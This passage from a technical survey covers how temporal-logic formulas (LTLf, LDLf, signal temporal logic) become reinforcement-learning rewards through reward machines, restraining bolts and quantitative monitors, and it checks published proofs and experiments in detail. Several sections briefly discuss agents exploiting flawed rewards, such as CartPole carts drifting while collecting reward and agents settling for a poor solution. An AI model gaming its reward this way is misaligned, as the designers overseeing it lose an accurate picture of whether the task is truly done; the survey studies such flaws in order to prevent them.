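Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that each of these updates is an ordinary Q-learning update on the product process. The algorithm therefore converges to an optimal policy as the number and length of episodes go to infinity, provided it stores its estimates in tables. Replacing the tables with neural networks removes this guarantee, but in the 2018 experiments the neural version still found better policies faster than hierarchical methods, which learn a separate policy for each subtask.

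A reward machine can base the reward on any property of the history that a finite set of regular expressions can describe. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition, and the sets of traces they describe are called regular languages. LTLf can describe only some of these languages. For example, a reward machine with two states can reward every second delivery, but no LTLf formula is true of exactly the traces with an even number of deliveries. LDLf can describe all regular languages, and De Giacomo and colleagues show that a list of LDLf formulas, each paired with a number, can reproduce any reward machine. Neither reward machines nor these logics can express tasks that require counting without limit, such as making as many deliveries as there were orders. Those tasks need a monitor with an unbounded counter.

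### Payments for each verdict

A designer can also assign a separate reward to each of the four verdicts. De Giacomo and colleagues write such a monitoring reward as (φ, r, c, s, f). The agent receives r while the formula φ is currently true, c while it is currently false, s once it is permanently true, and f once it is permanently false. An ordinary formula with reward r is the special case (φ, r, 0, r, 0).

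For the parcel formula a designer might choose 10 for "currently true", −1 for "currently false" and −20 for "false". The payment for "true" doesn't matter, because this formula never gets that verdict. The robot that delivers the parcel and then rolls into the pond earns:

| State | Verdict | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| {} | currently false | −1 |
| {a} | currently false | −1 |
| {} | currently false | −1 |
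| {b} | currently true | 10 |
| {w} | false | −20 |

From then on the robot earns −20 at every step, because the verdict can't change. If the episode length is fixed, the training program can calculate the rest of the return as soon as the robot touches the water.

The designer still has to choose the numbers carefully. Suppose the reward for "false" were 0 instead of −20, and the episode ended on delivery. With γ = 0.9, a robot whose dry route to a delivery takes eight steps would get a return of about −1.4 by following it. If it entered the water on its first move, it would avoid the further rewards of −1 and get a higher return of −1.

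It is also easy to attach a reward to the wrong verdict. De Giacomo and colleagues express the rewards of several standard test problems in their notation, including Taxi, where the agent has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. The main formula has the same form as F(a ∧ F b) and gives 20 for "true" and −1 for "currently false", which matches the original reward. Taxi also has a penalty of −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, which they express as F *bad_action* with −10 for "currently true" and 0 for everything else. But once a bad action has occurred, no continuation can undo it, so the verdict goes straight from "currently false" to "true" and, as printed, the penalty never applies. Moving the −10 to "true" wouldn't help, because the agent would then receive it at every later step. The formula F(*bad_action* ∧ *last*) works, where *last* holds only at the final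 position of the trace so far, because it is "currently true" after a step with a bad action and "currently false" after any other.

The paper contains constructions, proofs and examples like these but no training runs, so no experiment could expose this kind of mistake. An agent trained on the printed version would have had no reason to avoid illegal pick-ups except the lost time.

### Adding a formula to an existing reward

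So far the formula has supplied the entire reward, but in 2019 De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues proposed adding a formula's reward to one the agent already has. They called this a "restraining bolt", after a science-fiction device that keeps robots obedient. The agent has its own task and its own features for describing the world. Somebody else, such as a safety authority, writes LTLf or LDLf formulas over a possibly different set of features and attaches rewards to them. The agent learns from the sum of both rewards, with the state of the bolt's automaton added to its own state.

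With the hand-written rewards and γ = 0.9, the delivery robot's return is 7.29 on the dry route and 8 on the route through the stream. A bolt with its own water sensor could monitor G ¬w and add −1 to the reward at every step where the verdict is "false". That happens on both steps of the wet route, so its return falls to 8 − 1 − 0.9 = 6.1, and the dry route now has the higher return. The robot doesn't need the formula or the sensor readings to learn to take the dry route. De Giacomo and colleagues restate the 2019 theorem that learning with such rewards reduces to ordinary learning on the product process, even when the formulas and the transition probabilities are hidden from the agent.

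However, the bolt doesn't block any action. With an added reward of −0.3 instead of −1, the wet route would still be worth 7.43 and the robot would still wade. A restraining bolt is a reward monitor, and whether the agent follows the rule depends on how the rewards the bolt adds compare with what the agent gains by breaking the rule.

### The sparse-reward problem

Memory lets the reward recognise a delivery, but it doesn't help the robot discover how to make one. Under a Boolean reward monitor for the parcel formula, the robot receives 0 at every step until the delivery. Suppose only one sequence of ten moves completes the task within the step limit, and the robot starts by choosing among four directions at random. It will succeed about once in a million episodes (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). If Q-learning starts with all its estimates at 0, every update before the first success gives 0 + γ × 0. The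 robot therefore learns nothing from its failures, even those in which it collected the parcel and nearly reached the house.

This problem arises with formulas that start as currently false and need a long sequence of events to become true. It doesn't arise with G ¬w, which is currently true from the start on dry ground, so the monitor gives a reward at every step until the robot enters the water. Learning from counterfactual machine states helps somewhat. A robot that reaches the house without the parcel learns what that step would be worth if it were carrying the parcel, but it still has to reach the house by chance first.

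Planning algorithms have a similar difficulty even though they know the transition probabilities. Camacho and colleagues explain that the leading planners they used look only a limited number of moves ahead. If the formula's reward lies beyond that range, the planner has no basis for preferring one move to another. Camacho and colleagues therefore reshaped the rewards to guide the planner earlier, using a method that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Performance improved significantly on planning competition problems to which they had added non-Markovian rewards.

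## How can a monitor reward partial progress towards a formula?

A Boolean monitor for the parcel formula gives the delivery robot no reward until it delivers the parcel, however close it comes. A quantitative semantics replaces true and false with a degree of satisfaction, so a better attempt can earn a larger reward. Adalat and Belardinelli use such a semantics for LTLf in a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. They give a procedure that turns any LTLf formula into a monitor, and they compare the resulting rewards with Boolean and handwritten ones in 12 environments.

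### Degrees of truth

Atoms can already have values between 0 and 1, so a few rules are enough to extend these values to whole formulas. The rules for "not", "and" and "or" come from fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed in the 1960s for statements that are true to a degree.

| Formula | Value at position i |
|---|---|
| p | the value of atom p at i |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two values |
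| φ ∨ ψ | the higher of the two values |
| X φ | the value of φ at i + 1, or 0 if i is the last position |
| F φ | the highest value of φ from i to the end |
| G φ | the lowest value of φ from i to the end |
| φ U ψ | the highest score of any position j from i to the end, where the score of j is the lower of ψ's value at j and φ's lowest value from i up to, but not including, j |

These rules agree with ordinary LTLf if every atom is 0 or 1, but they can give odd results for values in between. If p has the value 0.5, then so does p ∧ ¬p, and a monitor would give half its reward for a formula that no trace can satisfy.

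Suppose the delivery robot works on a road of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, with the depot at 0 and the house at 4. Let a be 1 minus a quarter of the distance to the depot, and let b be the same for the house. To find the value of F(a ∧ F b), take the value of a at one moment and the value of b at the same moment or later, keep the lower of the two, and choose the moments that make the result as high as possible. A robot that starts on square 1, fetches the parcel and delivers it gets these values:

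| Square | a | b | F(a ∧ F b) so far | Boolean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value rises as the robot approaches the house, giving guidance that the Boolean version lacks. But it stays the same while the robot fetches the parcel, because "and" takes the lower of the two values, which is b at that stage.

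A robot that walks straight from square 1 to the house gets 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, although it never collects the parcel. It gets these rewards because it started one square from the depot, where the graded atom a has the value 0.75. The designer could avoid this by keeping atom a Boolean and grading only b. The robot without the parcel would then get 0 throughout, and the one that makes the delivery would get 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. But nothing would then guide the robot to the depot.

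### Registers and weights

A Boolean monitor's memory is the current state of its automaton. Adalat and Belardinelli add registers, which store numbers such as the highest value an atom has had so far. Their quantitative reward monitor has a finite set of states, including an initial state, a set of registers, rules for updating the state and the registers, and a reward function. The reward is the value of one particular register multiplied by a weight ρ.

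The designer supplies a list of specification-reward pairs (φ, ρ), where φ is a formula and ρ is its weight. Each pair gets a monitor, and the agent normally receives the sum of the monitors' outputs. The procedure builds each monitor from the innermost parts of the formula outwards and stores the monitor for each part to avoid building it twice.

| Part of the formula | What its register contains |
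|---|---|
| ⊤ ("true") | always 1 |
| p, outside any temporal operator | the value of p in the first state |
| p, inside a temporal operator | the latest value of p |
| ¬ψ | 1 minus the register for ψ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two registers |
| X ψ | the same as for an atom, but read from the next state |
| F ψ | the highest value of ψ's register so far, starting from 0 |
| G ψ | the lowest value of ψ's register so far, starting from 1 |
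| φ U ψ | the highest value so far of "the lower of φ's minimum and ψ's maximum" |
| F G ψ or G F ψ | the latest value of ψ |

"Until" needs two helper registers, one for the minimum of φ and one for the maximum of ψ. "Release" uses the same registers with minimum and maximum swapped.

For CartPole the pairs are (F G *reach_goal*, 2) and (G *balanced*, 4). The goal is at position 2, and the graded *reach_goal* is the cart's position divided by 2, or 0 if the position is at most 0.01. Its Boolean version is true within 0.1 of the goal. The following four steps are an invented example with the published atoms and weights:

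| Tilt (radians) | Position | *balanced* | Lowest *balanced* so far | *reach_goal* | Quantitative reward | Boolean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.25 | 4.12 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.5 | 3.09 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.952 | 0.522 | 0.75 | 3.59 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 1.95 | 0.856 | 0.522 | 0.975 | 4.04 | 6 |

In the first row, for example, *balanced* is (0.209 − 0.02) / 0.209 = 0.904, and the reward is 2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.904 = 4.12. The quantitative reward reflects each move towards the goal, while the Boolean reward stays the same until the cart arrives. But after the wobble in the second row, the agent can't earn anything extra by keeping the pole straighter, because the reward for G *balanced* depends only on the worst moment of the episode so far.

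The printed definition of *reach_goal* has no upper limit. At position 2.2 it gives 1.1, which is outside the permitted range, and the agent would earn more for overshooting the goal than for stopping there.

Intermediate rewards like these can change which policy is best. Adalat and Belardinelli mention a method that avoids this and is compatible with their monitors, although they don't use it in their experiments. In potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, the designer chooses a function Φ of the state and adds

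γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over an episode with discounting, the added terms cancel in pairs. If Φ is 0 at the end of every episode, only −Φ of the starting state remains. It is the same for every policy, so it can't change their ranking. The degree of satisfaction could serve as Φ if the state included the monitor's memory. The robot that skips the depot would then have no lasting gain from its 0.75.

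### A safety rule that overrides other rewards

When the agent receives the sum of the monitors' rewards, it can make up for violating one formula with rewards from the others. Adalat and Belardinelli prevent this for safety formulas, which they identify by the absence of "until", the same syntactic shortcut as for LTL. Once the trace violates such a formula, the agent receives a fixed amount ζ, which is zero or negative, at every remaining step, whatever the other monitors output. In their example, a self-driving car that runs a red light shouldn't be able to recover to a positive return. In their view, the earlier papers on temporal-logic rewards that they review overlooked this kind of veto.

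With the pairs (F(a ∧ F b), 1) and (G ¬w, 1) and Boolean labels, the robot that delivers the parcel and then rolls into the pond should, by the semantics, earn 1, 1, 1 and 2 before it reaches the pond. In the pond it should earn another 1 without the rule, or ζ with it. The robot keeps the 5 it has already earned, so its return can still be positive. How much the rule deters a violation depends on the rewards it cuts off. In Island Navigation the agent earns 100 for every dry step, so the rule cuts off a lot. If the agent were receiving only a time penalty, a ζ of 0 would leave it better off.

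A graded formula is violated only when its value is 0. In CartPole, a tilt of 0.2 radians still gives *balanced* a value of 0.04, so there is no violation until the pole reaches the limit of 0.209 radians, where the episode ends anyway.

Applied literally, the rule would also block the rewards in some of the experiments. For Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, Adalat and Belardinelli give the Boolean monitor the pair (G *outside_viewport*, −20), evidently to penalise flying out of view. This has the form of a safety formula, and the lander violates it as soon as it is *inside* the view. For Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, one of the formulas is G *smooth*, where *smooth* is 0 unless the forward speed is between 0.02 and 0.22. A robot that starts from a standstill violates it immediately. The agents still learned something in both environments, so the program probably applies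 the rule more selectively than the definition does.

### Three checks on the proofs

Adalat and Belardinelli claim that the reward register always equals the formula's degree of satisfaction, that the number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the length of the formula, and that the best policy needs no memory beyond the state of the product process. The calculations below are not in their paper and apply to the construction as printed, which may differ from the accompanying code.

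**Correctness.** The paper illustrates the construction with ¬a U (a ∧ F b), which means that a hasn't occurred until some moment at which it does occur, with b at that moment or later. The trace {a}, {b} satisfies it. At position 0, a is true and b follows, and there are no earlier positions at which a has to be absent. The semantics therefore give 1. The registers give 0:

| After | Lowest ¬a so far | Highest b so far | Highest "a and highest b" so far | Reward register |
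|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {b} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Boolean monitor that the authors draw for the same formula, in the same figure, correctly outputs 1 after {b}.

There are two separate mistakes. "Until" requires its left side to hold only before the right side becomes true, but the register for the minimum of ¬a includes the current step. The occurrence of a that should complete the formula therefore sets the minimum to 0, so the monitor outputs 0 for this formula on every trace with Boolean labels. Even p U q gets 0 on the trace {p}, {q}.

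The other mistake is in the handling of nested operators. In a ∧ F b, the value of F b should depend on what happens after a, but its register contains the highest b seen *so far*, which is the value of O b, "b now or at some earlier step". So for F(a ∧ F b), the delivery half of the parcel formula, the printed registers compute F(a ∧ O b). They would reward a robot that visits the house before the depot and give 0 to a robot that collects the parcel and then delivers it.

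For the authors' example formula, three registers are enough if they work as follows, where a(n) and b(n) are the labels at step n:

- m(n) = min(m(n − 1), 1 − a(n))
- u(n) = max(u(n − 1), min(m(n − 1), a(n)))
- v(n) = max(v(n − 1), min(u(n), b(n)))

The registers start with m(0) = 1 and u(0) = v(0) = 0. The register m records how fully a has been absent, u records how well some occurrence of a has met the "until" condition, and v, the reward, records how well b has followed. Because u uses m from the step before, the current value of a doesn't lower the value of m used to compute u.

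| After | m | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {a} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {b} | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These registers also compute the correct values for graded labels. If a is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 over three steps and b is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, then v is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which matches the semantics. The registers as printed stay at 0.1.

Adalat and Belardinelli assert in their proof of correctness that the semantics of "until" equal the highest value of min(min φ, max ψ) over the trace, but the trace {p}, {q} is a counterexample. The registers as printed are correct for F or G applied to a statement about a single state.

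Repairing the registers one formula at a time works for this example, but no repair can keep the monitor this small for every formula. The construction adds at most three registers for each operator, so the number of registers grows linearly with the length of the formula. If the labels are all 0 or 1, the registers are too, because minimum, maximum and "1 minus" produce only 0 or 1 from such inputs. Ten such registers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. In general, the number of settings is singly exponential in the length of the formula, and it remains so when multiplied by the linear number of states.

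A monitor with finitely many settings is a deterministic finite automaton, and for some LTLf formulas even the smallest such automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. So a construction with so few registers must give wrong values for some formulas. The number of states is linear, as claimed, but only because the states advance in the same way whatever the labels are and the registers hold all memory of events.

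Adalat and Belardinelli note that one can also build alternating automata for LTLf in linear time. This is compatible with the lower bound because an alternating automaton can be in many states at once. Converting it to a deterministic automaton can still cause the doubly exponential growth.

The reward depends on the monitor's registers, but the paper defines each state of the product process as a monitor state and an environment state, without the register values. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The specification includes the pair (F *reach_goal*, 50), where *reach_goal* rises linearly from 0 at position −1.2 to 1 at the goal, position 0.5. A car at position −0.5 that has never been further right earns 50 × 0.41 ≈ 20.6 from this pair. If it has already been at position 0 and rolled back, it earns 50 × 0.71 ≈ 35.3 at the same place and speed.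 The reward therefore isn't Markovian in this product, so the claim that a memoryless policy is enough doesn't follow.

Adding the register values to the state solves the problem. The state space remains finite with Boolean labels. With graded labels, a register can take many values. A neural network can handle these as an extra input, but they can greatly enlarge the table in tabular Q-learning. Adalat and Belardinelli do not state whether the agents in their experiments received the register values.

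### What the experiments compared

The errors in "until" and in nested operators do not affect the experiments, because the formulas there only apply F, G, F G or G F to statements about a single state, sometimes joined by "and" or "or". So no experiment tested whether a quantitative monitor can reward events in the right order. Even in Taxi, where the order matters, separate formulas cover reaching the passenger and reaching the destination.

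Adalat and Belardinelli trained agents in each environment on three rewards: one written by hand, one from a Boolean monitor and one from a quantitative monitor. For six environments with continuous movement, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a neural-network method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They ran each combination 10 times for 500,000 steps, or 1,000,000 for Pendulum. For six grid worlds, they used tabular Q-learning, with 500 runs of 2,000 episodes, each at most 100 steps long.

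The table shows average task completion in per cent, measured by the score that the agent never sees. The last column compares the specifications the authors list for the two monitors.

| Environment and task | Handwritten | Boolean | Quantitative | Differences between the monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PPO* | | | | |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-link arm | 99.07 | 4.84 | 94.77 | formulas, weights, atoms |
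| CartPole: balance a pole, reach a position | 44.67 | 30.92 | 33.34 | atoms |
| Mountain Car: get up a hill | 39.82 | 37.04 | 42.28 | formulas, atoms |
| Pendulum: swing upright and stay there | 74.39 | 45.03 | 72.11 | atoms |
| Bipedal Walker: walk without falling | 16.78 | 7.43 | 14.43 | atoms |
| Lunar Lander: land softly on a pad | 57.45 | 43.44 | 45.61 | formulas, atoms |
| *Q-learning* | | | | |
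| Frozen Lake: cross without falling in | 58.86 | 62.16 | 58.96 | none |
| Cliff Walking: reach the goal past a cliff | 85.33 | 84.38 | 84.95 | none |
| Taxi: fetch and drop off a passenger | 71.19 | 46.50 | 52.76 | formulas |
| Island Navigation: reach the goal, stay dry | 96.81 | 76.37 | 76.72 | none |
| Conveyor Belt: save a vase from falling | 60.96 | 27.10 | 28.70 | formulas, atoms |
| Sokoban: reach the goal, keep the box out of corners | 50.23 | 52.00 | 53.15 | formulas, atoms |

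These figures average over all training episodes, so they depend on both how quickly the agent learned and how good it became. In the Q-learning runs, every action was random at first. If the share of random actions fell once per episode, as is usual, it reached its minimum of 5% only at about the 2,000th episode, when training ended.

The quantitative monitor has a higher average than the Boolean one in 11 of 12 environments, and all 11 leads are larger than the reported 95% confidence intervals. It beats the handwritten reward in three environments (Mountain Car, Sokoban and Frozen Lake), though its 0.10-point lead in Frozen Lake is within the intervals. Adalat and Belardinelli note that they used only information available to the agent, while some handwritten rewards use more.

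The Frozen Lake result makes the quantitative monitor's smaller leads elsewhere hard to trust. In Frozen Lake, both monitors use the same formulas, weights and Boolean atoms, so they should output the same rewards. Yet the Boolean monitor is ahead by 3.2 points, with intervals of only ±0.10. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap over 500 runs, so the two programs probably differ in some other way. The result also contradicts Adalat and Belardinelli's statement that a quantitative monitor should never do worse than a Boolean one. In six of the other environments, including CartPole and Sokoban, the quantitative monitor leads by less than 3.2 points, so the same unknown difference could explain its lead.

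The graded monitor's larger leads are in Acrobot, Pendulum, Bipedal Walker, Taxi and Mountain Car. Of these, only Pendulum and Bipedal Walker use the same formulas and weights for both monitors, and their Boolean atoms are extremely strict. In Pendulum, *upright* is true only if the cosine of the angle is exactly 1, which hardly ever happens in a continuous simulation. In Bipedal Walker, the Boolean atoms are true only when the graded ones are at least 0.99. For *upright*, that allows a tilt of 0.004 radians, or about a quarter of a degree. Graded rewards clearly worked better than Boolean monitors that gave almost no positive reward, but a Boolean monitor with looser thresholds might have done much better.

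Acrobot has a sparse reward because the arm has to swing several times before it can reach the target height. With the quantitative monitor, task completion rose from under 5% to almost 95%. But this monitor also had a formula for upward speed and a weight of 50 instead of 10 for reaching the goal, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of graded atoms.

Mountain Car also has an extra formula for speed, because Adalat and Belardinelli found no simple Boolean version of it. The score of 42.28% is the best of the three but corresponds to an average final position of about −0.48. In the standard version of the environment, the car starts between −0.6 and −0.4, so a car that stayed where it started would score about the same. The average doesn't show how many cars reached the top.

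In Conveyor Belt, neither monitor came close to matching the handwritten reward. Adalat and Belardinelli say the task is difficult because the agent has four or five steps to push the vase off the belt and the episode continues after the vase breaks. The quantitative monitor also rewards the agent for being close to the vase, as an alternative to getting it off the belt. An agent right next to the vase already has a value of 0.92 for that part, so pushing the vase to safety adds only 0.08 at that moment.

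The paper reports that distance was a poor measure of progress in small grids, because squares close to the goal can be beside a cliff or behind an obstacle. It concludes that the advantage of a quantitative monitor depends entirely on how well someone can define progress from the states.

The evidence for faster learning is weaker. Adalat and Belardinelli also measured convergence by when the rewards stopped changing. By this measure, training with the quantitative monitor never converged in the six PPO environments. In the grid worlds, it converged in fewer episodes than with the Boolean monitor in three cases and in more episodes in the other three. The episode numbers are also puzzling, because the criterion compares checkpoints 32 episodes apart over five intervals. No run could therefore meet it before episode 160, but the average for Cliff Walking with the quantitative monitor is 2.3.

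The task-completion score also somewhat favours the quantitative monitor. In Mountain Car, Pendulum and Bipedal Walker, as in CartPole, the score's graded atoms also appear in that monitor's reward, so an agent that learns to increase their values does well on both.

No experiment tested whether a monitor could detect specification gaming. The authors used Island Navigation, Conveyor Belt and Sokoban from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where they concern safe exploration and side effects, but not the environments that Leike and colleagues designed for reward gaming. They also didn't run the monitors on agents trained with the handwritten rewards, which would have been a simple way to use the monitors as an independent check.

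## How are deadlines and continuous measurements turned into rewards?

LTLf can require the delivery robot to collect the parcel before delivering it, but it can't directly express a deadline such as "within three seconds", and it can express a condition on speed only after someone has defined an atom for that condition. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, can express both directly. Its basic statements are inequalities on real-valued measurements, such as "speed < 2", and its temporal operators can have time bounds. F_[0,3] φ means that φ holds at some moment in the next 3 seconds, and G_[0,3] φ means that φ holds throughout the next 3 seconds.

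### Robustness

The robustness of a formula is the signed margin by which a signal satisfies or violates it. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, define it recursively, with rules close to those for degrees of satisfaction between 0 and 1:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x < c | c minus the value of x at t |
| x > c | the value of x at t, minus c |
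| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two |
| φ ∨ ψ | the higher of the two |
| F_[a,b] φ | the highest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| G_[a,b] φ | the lowest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |

Suppose the robot has to come within 1 metre of the house in the first 3 seconds, and its speed has to stay below 2 metres per second for the whole episode. With d for distance and v for speed, and one measurement per second from 0 to 4, the formula is

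F_[0,3](d < 1) ∧ G_[0,4](v < 2)

| Second | d | v | 1 − d | 2 − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | −3.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The distance half has a robustness of 0.4, the highest value of 1 − d up to second 3. The 0.6 at second 4 comes after the deadline and doesn't count. The speed half has a robustness of 0.3, the lowest value of 2 − v. The whole formula gets the lower of the two, 0.3. The robot would therefore still satisfy the formula if every measurement were off by less than 0.3. Deshmukh and colleagues count a formula with a robustness of exactly 0 as satisfied, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats the result as inconclusive.

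The speed margin of 0.3 is in metres per second and the 0.4 is in metres, so which one is smaller depends on the units. In kilometres per hour, the speed margin would be 1.08, and the robustness of the same drive would be 0.4 instead of 0.3. Changing the units can change which half of the formula determines the reward, but it can't turn a satisfied formula into a violated one.

### Why robustness is awkward as a reward

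Robustness depends on the history of the signal, so it isn't a Markovian reward, but some formulas need very little memory to compute it. For F(a ∧ F b), the delivery half of the parcel formula, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that storing two numbers is enough: the highest value of a so far, and the highest value so far of min(current b, highest a so far). This construction gets the order of the two events right, unlike the registers printed in Adalat and Belardinelli's paper a decade later.

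Deadlines need more memory, because the reward depends on when things happened as well as whether they did. If the robot has to visit a charger at least every three seconds, its best move depends on how long ago it last visited one.

Another difficulty is that a monitor can't always compute the exact robustness before the time window closes. The simplest online monitors, as *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes them, report "unknown" until the signal so far decides the formula. Deshmukh and colleagues instead compute a robustness interval, which contains every value the robustness could still take. For moments that haven't happened yet, they use the lowest and highest possible values of each inequality. If d always lies between 0 and 5 and v between 0 and 3, the robot's intervals are:

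| After second | F_[0,3](d < 1) | G_[0,4](v < 2) | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 1 | −1 to 0.8 | −3 to 0.8 |
| 1 | −1.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.3 | −1.5 to 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 to 1 | −1 to 0.3 | −1 to 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −1 to 0.3 | −1 to 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The formula is certain to be true if the whole interval is above zero and certain to be false if it is all below zero. In most experiments on car-industry models and student assignments, stopping each simulation as soon as either condition was met saved 10–20% of the simulation time.

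The method needs known bounds, because if the robot had no maximum speed, the lower end of the interval would be minus infinity until the last second. Like an LTLf monitor, the method also allows for continuations that could never happen, so the interval can still include positive values when the robot is too far away to arrive on time.

Finally, minimum and maximum depend only on the most critical moment, as with G *balanced* in CartPole. Suppose a second robot drives at a constant 1.7 metres per second and passes the house without stopping, so its distances from the house are 4.0, 2.3, 0.6, 1.1 and 2.8 metres. Its distance margin is 0.4 and its speed margin is 0.3, so its robustness is 0.3, the same as for the robot that slowed down and stopped at the house.

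### Earlier methods

In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) stored the history in the agent's state, which is the sequence of its most recent positions, long enough to cover the time bounds inside the outermost operator. They also needed a reward for each step, so they replaced the maximum over time with a sum of exponentials. For a formula of the form F φ, the agent receives a reward of e^(βr) at each step, where r is the robustness of φ over the stored window and β is a large constant that makes the highest r dominate the sum.

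In one experiment, an agent on a grid of 16 squares had to visit two regions within every two-step window. Storing three positions increased the number of states from 16 to 676. After 2,000 training episodes, an agent trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of 500 test runs, compared with 73.2% for an agent rewarded only according to whether each window satisfied the inner formula. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit for near misses.

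However, the proof of the method's guarantee assumes that maximising an expected sum of exponentials is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of that sum, which isn't true in general when outcomes are random. Suppose β is 50, as in the paper, and one policy reaches a robustness of 0.5 in every episode, while another reaches 1 in one episode out of a hundred and fails in the rest. The second policy's expected reward is about 700 million times higher.

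Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, avoided storing histories by giving the robustness as the reward once, at the end of the episode. They also introduced truncated linear temporal logic, which has inequalities and robustness but doesn't require time bounds. They argue that a designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge shouldn't have to specify how long it may take to open the door. They trained a Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster, and it succeeded in all 10 test trials. With a hand-tuned reward, it failed to learn when to open the gripper. They considered it an advantage that minimum and maximum focus learning on the current bottleneck, but they had to rescale the gripper's measurements by hand so that all parts of the formula counted equally.

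A single reward at the end doesn't tell the agent which of its actions helped. In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) therefore computed robustness over short windows and gave each state its own reward. One flaw they targeted was in the usual CartPole reward, which gives 1 for each step the pole stays up. An agent can collect this reward while the cart drifts slowly towards the edge, which they call reward hacking. Their formula also required the cart to stay near the centre and eventually almost stop. The agent trained with it learned to balance the pole for longer, but they reported episode durations and rewards but not drift, so the experiment doesn't show whether the formula fixed the flaw.

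They also trained a simulated quadrotor to get within 5 cm of its goal in 5 seconds. With the published settings, each window covers only half a second, so a quadrotor on schedule but still two seconds away would look like a failure in that window. They reported faster learning than with a handwritten reward, but warned that measurements on different scales contribute unequally to robustness and can make training erratic.

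*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still used stored histories, applying Aksaray and colleagues' construction to robustness against shifts in time.

### Reward machines that react to signals

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, keep the reward machine and change what triggers its transitions. A transition can require the lower end of a formula's robustness interval to be at least a threshold, or the upper end to be at most a threshold. With a threshold just above zero, the first kind of transition happens once the formula is certain to hold. Several machines can run in parallel, and the agent earns a weighted sum of their rewards.

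They use short formulas for these transitions and long ones only for evaluating complete episodes, because the interval for a long formula gives little information until the episode is nearly over. In a simulated motorway, for example, one transition formula is true when the agent has stayed out of the right-hand lane for 10 steps. An evaluation formula with a horizon of 100 steps is true if the agent at some point stays in that lane for 15 steps. They check all the formulas on 100 test episodes every 100,000 training steps. Lowering the reward for staying out of the lane made agents satisfy the evaluation formula more often.

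The evaluation formulas are independent monitors, but they use the same lane inequality as the transition formulas, so a badly chosen lane threshold would affect both. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues used the evaluation formulas to track the effect of different rewards and didn't test whether they would detect reward gaming.

Their CartPole experiment comes closer to detecting unwanted behaviour. The cart had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. The agent earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some agents settled near A and collected about 800 per episode, although completing the task brought about 3,000. To discourage this, the researchers added a second machine that ended the episode when this formula became true:

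F_[100,200] G_[0,300](x < 0)

The formula requires the cart to stay on the left for 300 steps, starting somewhere between steps 100 and 200. With this machine, all ten training runs eventually reached about 3,000. The formula can't become true before step 400 of a 500-step episode, so an agent loses at most about 200 when the episode ends. Going to B was already the best policy under the original rewards, so the monitor helped agents escape a poor solution rather than correcting a reward that favoured the wrong one. Someone also had to know about the problem to write the formula.

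In the third experiment, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door on grids from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12. On the largest grid, agents with the reward machine took 27 steps on average, and agents with the standard reward took 926. These figures come from few runs. The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with the standard reward succeeding in one run out of five on the 12 × 12 grid, but also in one out of five on the 6 × 6 grid and all five on the 7 × 7 grid. The reward machine also had an intermediate stage for picking up the key, which the standard reward lacked. The formulas use only yes-or-no facts such as holding the key, so the experiment supports splitting the task into stages but is not evidence for signal temporal logic.

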